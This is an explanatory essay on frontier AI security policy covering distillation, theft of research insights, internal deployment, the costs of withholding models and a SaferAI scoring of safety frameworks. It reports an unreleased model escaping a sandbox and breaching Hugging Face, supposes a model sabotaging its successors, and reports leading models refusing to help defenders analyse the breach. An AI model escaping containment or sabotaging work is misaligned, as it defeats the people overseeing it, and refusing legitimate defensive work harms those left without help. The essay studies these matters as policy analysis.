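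Distillation is another way around security. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It gets the answers as any customer would, without access to the weights. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the White House stepped up accusations in July 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and hinted at sanctions.

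Developers have some defences against distillation, such as looking for accounts that send suspiciously many questions. Filters that block answers about weapons also keep those answers out of the imitator's training data, although the copy may still gain general skill in science or programming. Holding a model back slows distillation too, because outsiders cannot distil a model that the company has not made available.

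### Stealing the method instead of the model

A rival might also learn how a developer built its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, training methods and ways to get better performance from a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

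Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's study of model weights to these insights, using the same five classes of attacker. They consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They list 44 attack methods in nine categories. Most come from the RAND study, but six are new, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

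These methods matter because limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but do little to protect an insight, which may take only a tiny amount of data to convey. The idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and talkative former employees.

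The report sets out five insight security levels. Each adds to the one below and to the matching level for weights:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private versions of AI tools for internal tests, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments for research, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
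| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation of compartments, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | No one working across the top compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The higher security levels for secrets would be harder on researchers than the equivalent levels for weights, because the secrets are in people's heads and conversations. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict compartments prevent that. Most intelligence experts considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential for defending against states, while some ordinary computer security experts doubted that they were worth the money.

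A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn it into a model, and some insights lose their value within weeks as others discover them. But a well-equipped rival can apply a good insight to every model it builds afterwards. A company that protects its weights to SL4 could therefore still lose its lead if insights leak through its staff.

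### How much time protection buys

Securing a model's weights delays the spread of a capability only until people can get it some other way. If a thief would steal a model one month after training ends, and an open model would match it six months after training ends, even perfect security would delay the spread by only five months.

The published lags between closed and open models understate the delay in one respect, because they start from the day the closed model goes on sale. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026. If an open model had matched them six months after the June release, it would have arrived ten months after Anthropic first had the ability.

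Whether a delay of that length is enough depends on the threat. For hacking, it can be very useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems. Anthropic's partners found a great many flaws this way between April and July. But a fix protects only the people who install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which the open model GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

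A delay of a few months helps much less against biological weapons than against hacking, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown disease in that time. If open models gain the same ability, guarding one company's weights only postpones the danger. The danger may take longer to arrive than the hacking figures imply, because someone with good instructions still has to do the laboratory work. Even so, protection has to include the companies that publish weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework did not appear to cover open models.

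For automated AI research, a lead of several months could matter a great deal, because a competitor that has to wait for open models falls further behind as progress speeds up. This is the strongest argument for strong security despite the spread of open models, but keeping the lead also requires protecting the research methods.

The objection rules out relying on security to contain an ability permanently, but the delay can still be valuable, depending on how defenders, governments and other developers use it.

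### Dangers that arise before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described another incident the day before, in which a model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, and posted to GitHub. According to Fortune (2026), the same unreleased model was involved in both incidents. A check that applied only at release would therefore have come too late to prevent either one.

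*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies would first use their most advanced AI systems internally, and it found almost no rules governing that use. A company can give an internal model privileged access to its systems and use it to help develop the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the public cannot complain about a product it never sees. Criticism often makes developers fix a released model that misbehaves, but they don't face that pressure over internal models.

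A lot can go wrong during several months of internal use. Suppose a thief has a 3 percent chance of stealing the weights in any month. Over the four months from February to June, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 percent. If the model doubles the pace of research during those months, the company also makes eight months of normal progress before the release check. A model with goals of its own could also sabotage its successors, even if it is never released to customers.

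A developer can put the check earlier, but it then has less evidence to go on:

| When the check happens | Available evidence | What it can still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts based on earlier or smaller models | Theft, sabotage, faster research and misuse | The forecast may be wrong |
| Before internal use | Tests of the new model | Sabotage, faster research and misuse | Someone may already have stolen the weights |
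| Before release | Tests and experience from staff | Misuse by customers | Internal harm may already have happened |

A check before training makes the most sense for security, because better buildings and chips take years to prepare and nobody can undo a theft. A forecast is a weak basis for stopping a project but a reasonable one for deciding where to store the weights. Monitoring and limits on what a model may do depend on how it behaves, so they can wait until the model exists. The developer should have them ready before staff connect it to important systems.

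Developers can reply that they learn about a model by using it. A ban on internal use would stop the safety research and testing that a release decision requires. Training also produces many intermediate versions, and fully reviewing each one would take longer than the training. These are good reasons to base the check on the type of use. Testers could study a new model in isolation before the company let it write security software or run experiments. Google DeepMind already treats high-risk internal use separately, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making models more capable.

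Outsiders also need a way to know what is happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points to medicine, where companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. The comparison is limited because a drug does not help its maker invent the next one, and AI developers change their models far more often than drug companies change their drugs. But it shows that a regulator can follow a product long before it goes on sale.

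Existing laws partly address internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that the word "deploy" in most of the rules it examined could be read to include internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that rules still don't specify what companies should disclose about internal use, and proposes specific facts to include in public reports and in confidential reports to regulators.

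Companies' own documents also have this gap. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on internal use. thezvi reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility about methods is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it is much harder to justify leaving open whether any rule applies inside the company, since several of the worst dangers begin there.

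### What holding back costs

The Hugging Face breach, carried out by an American company's model, also gave opponents of restrictions their best example. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse data from the attack, but leading American models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model.

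Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions. His company's business depends on open models, but his complaint was based on experience. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argued more generally that a safety regime leaves honest defenders worse off if it restricts them while attackers can use capable models anyway. He expects the problem to grow as open models improve.

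Olejnik's argument is convincing when the restricted model can do little that open models can't, because a refusal then hinders defenders but barely affects attackers. It is weaker for a model well ahead of the open ones, because attackers do not yet have an equivalent. This suggests that developers should relax a restriction once open models have caught up with the ability it covers. Under a framework with fixed thresholds, this does not happen automatically.

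Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, thinks Delangue overstates how much open models help defence. The Next Web quotes his point that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital needs longer. Access to a powerful model would not by itself provide the staff a hospital needs to install fixes.

Vetted access can resolve much of this conflict. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the breach, when Hugging Face had already found another tool. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that developers should change who gets access to which abilities instead of removing safeguards. For that to work in an emergency, developers have to approve hospitals, software companies and security teams beforehand.

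Holding a model back can also lead to deaths that its release would have prevented. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 people a month by speeding up medical research, so that a three-month delay would lead to 3,000 deaths. If immediate release added a 1 percent chance of a disaster that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, and the delay would be worthwhile. If it added only a 0.1 percent chance, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, and the delay would do more harm than good. The break-even point is 0.3 percent. These numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if the developer uses the three months to remove the danger. If the safeguards don't improve, the delay leads to the same 3,000 deaths without reducing the risk.

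Amodei acknowledges that competitors promote their more permissive models by pointing to Anthropic's strict biology filters, but he also says that Anthropic has caught and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A biologist blocked by Anthropic's filters loses little time if another company's model gives the same help, but a terrorist might also be able to use that model if its filters are weak.

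Restrictions could also favour the largest companies. If adequate security cost $100 million a year, it would take 20 percent of a company's revenue at $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.5 percent at $20 billion. Large companies also have lawyers and government contacts, and can help write rules that suit them. Calvin accused Anthropic of drafting a federal bill that would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model.

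When the White House threatened action against Chinese models in July, NVIDIA's chief executive published a letter opposing limits on open models. @IT reports that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week, so not all large developers want to close the market. But the signatories have commercial reasons for their views. NVIDIA, for instance, sells chips to people who run open models.

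Supporters of if-then commitments have a good answer to much of this criticism. As Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a well-designed commitment reduces the risk without affecting models that lack the dangerous ability. A small company should not have to build a shielded data centre for a modest medical model. But if its model can help make a biological weapon, the company is as dangerous as a large one with the same model, so its size is no reason to exempt it.

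Exempting models below the threshold still leaves developers with two burdens. They have to test a model to find out whether it is exempt, and safety margins subject some harmless models to the restrictions. Uncertain measurements increase both burdens. Governments could help by testing small developers' models at public expense and lending them secure computing sites. Without that help, a company that can afford to build a dangerous model but not to protect it has to sell itself to a richer company or stop development.

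Another objection is that holding models back gives someone the power to decide who gets them. A developer that chooses its trusted users can favour its friends, and so can a government that blocks releases without publishing its standards. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access have already encouraged customers to switch to Chinese models. A strict release rule that doesn't restrict internal use can concentrate power further, because the company then has the strongest model to itself for longer. Access could widen in stages, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the power to decide access harder to abuse.

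### Whether the frameworks bind anyone

A conditional rule restrains a developer only if others can tell when the condition applies and what the developer must then do. Stelling, Papadatos and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, looked for this kind of detail in twelve frameworks. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and organising the company so that someone is responsible.

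Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. It got 0 if it did not address the criterion, 50 for a reasonable account with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

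| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Some of the lowest scores were for looking for entirely new kinds of risk, where no company scored above 10 percent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

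Companies differed widely in how well they linked security to capability. G42 scored 90 percent for describing the security each level of capability requires, while OpenAI scored 10 percent because it did not say how much security would be enough. No company scored above 50 percent on showing that its safeguards would keep risk within the limit it accepts, or on clearly committing to stop if those safeguards fell short. A reader of these documents often cannot predict what a company would do after a bad test result.

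The scores measure what companies have written, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had led people to expect. Other companies have done better than their frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI suspended training jobs partly because of Astra, even though its framework had left open what security was necessary. Anthropic delayed its next training run after dropping its general promise to stop. SaferAI scored a version that still contained that promise, so the study cannot show how much the later change affected the document or the company's behaviour.

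A high score does not mean that a promise is wise, either. A company can describe a threshold in detail but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire outside auditors who lack the necessary skills. Scores also depend on the criteria chosen. Meta scored above Google DeepMind here, at 21 percent against 20, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

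Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that the criteria are based on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and a company that made up a figure would score higher without being any safer. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

That excuse is strongest for risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score only 39 percent, and weak for governance, where they score 75 percent but the typical company scores 20. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, order an internal audit or let outside evaluators publish their findings. For many governance practices, at least one company already has a fairly strong version that the others could copy while the science of testing improves.
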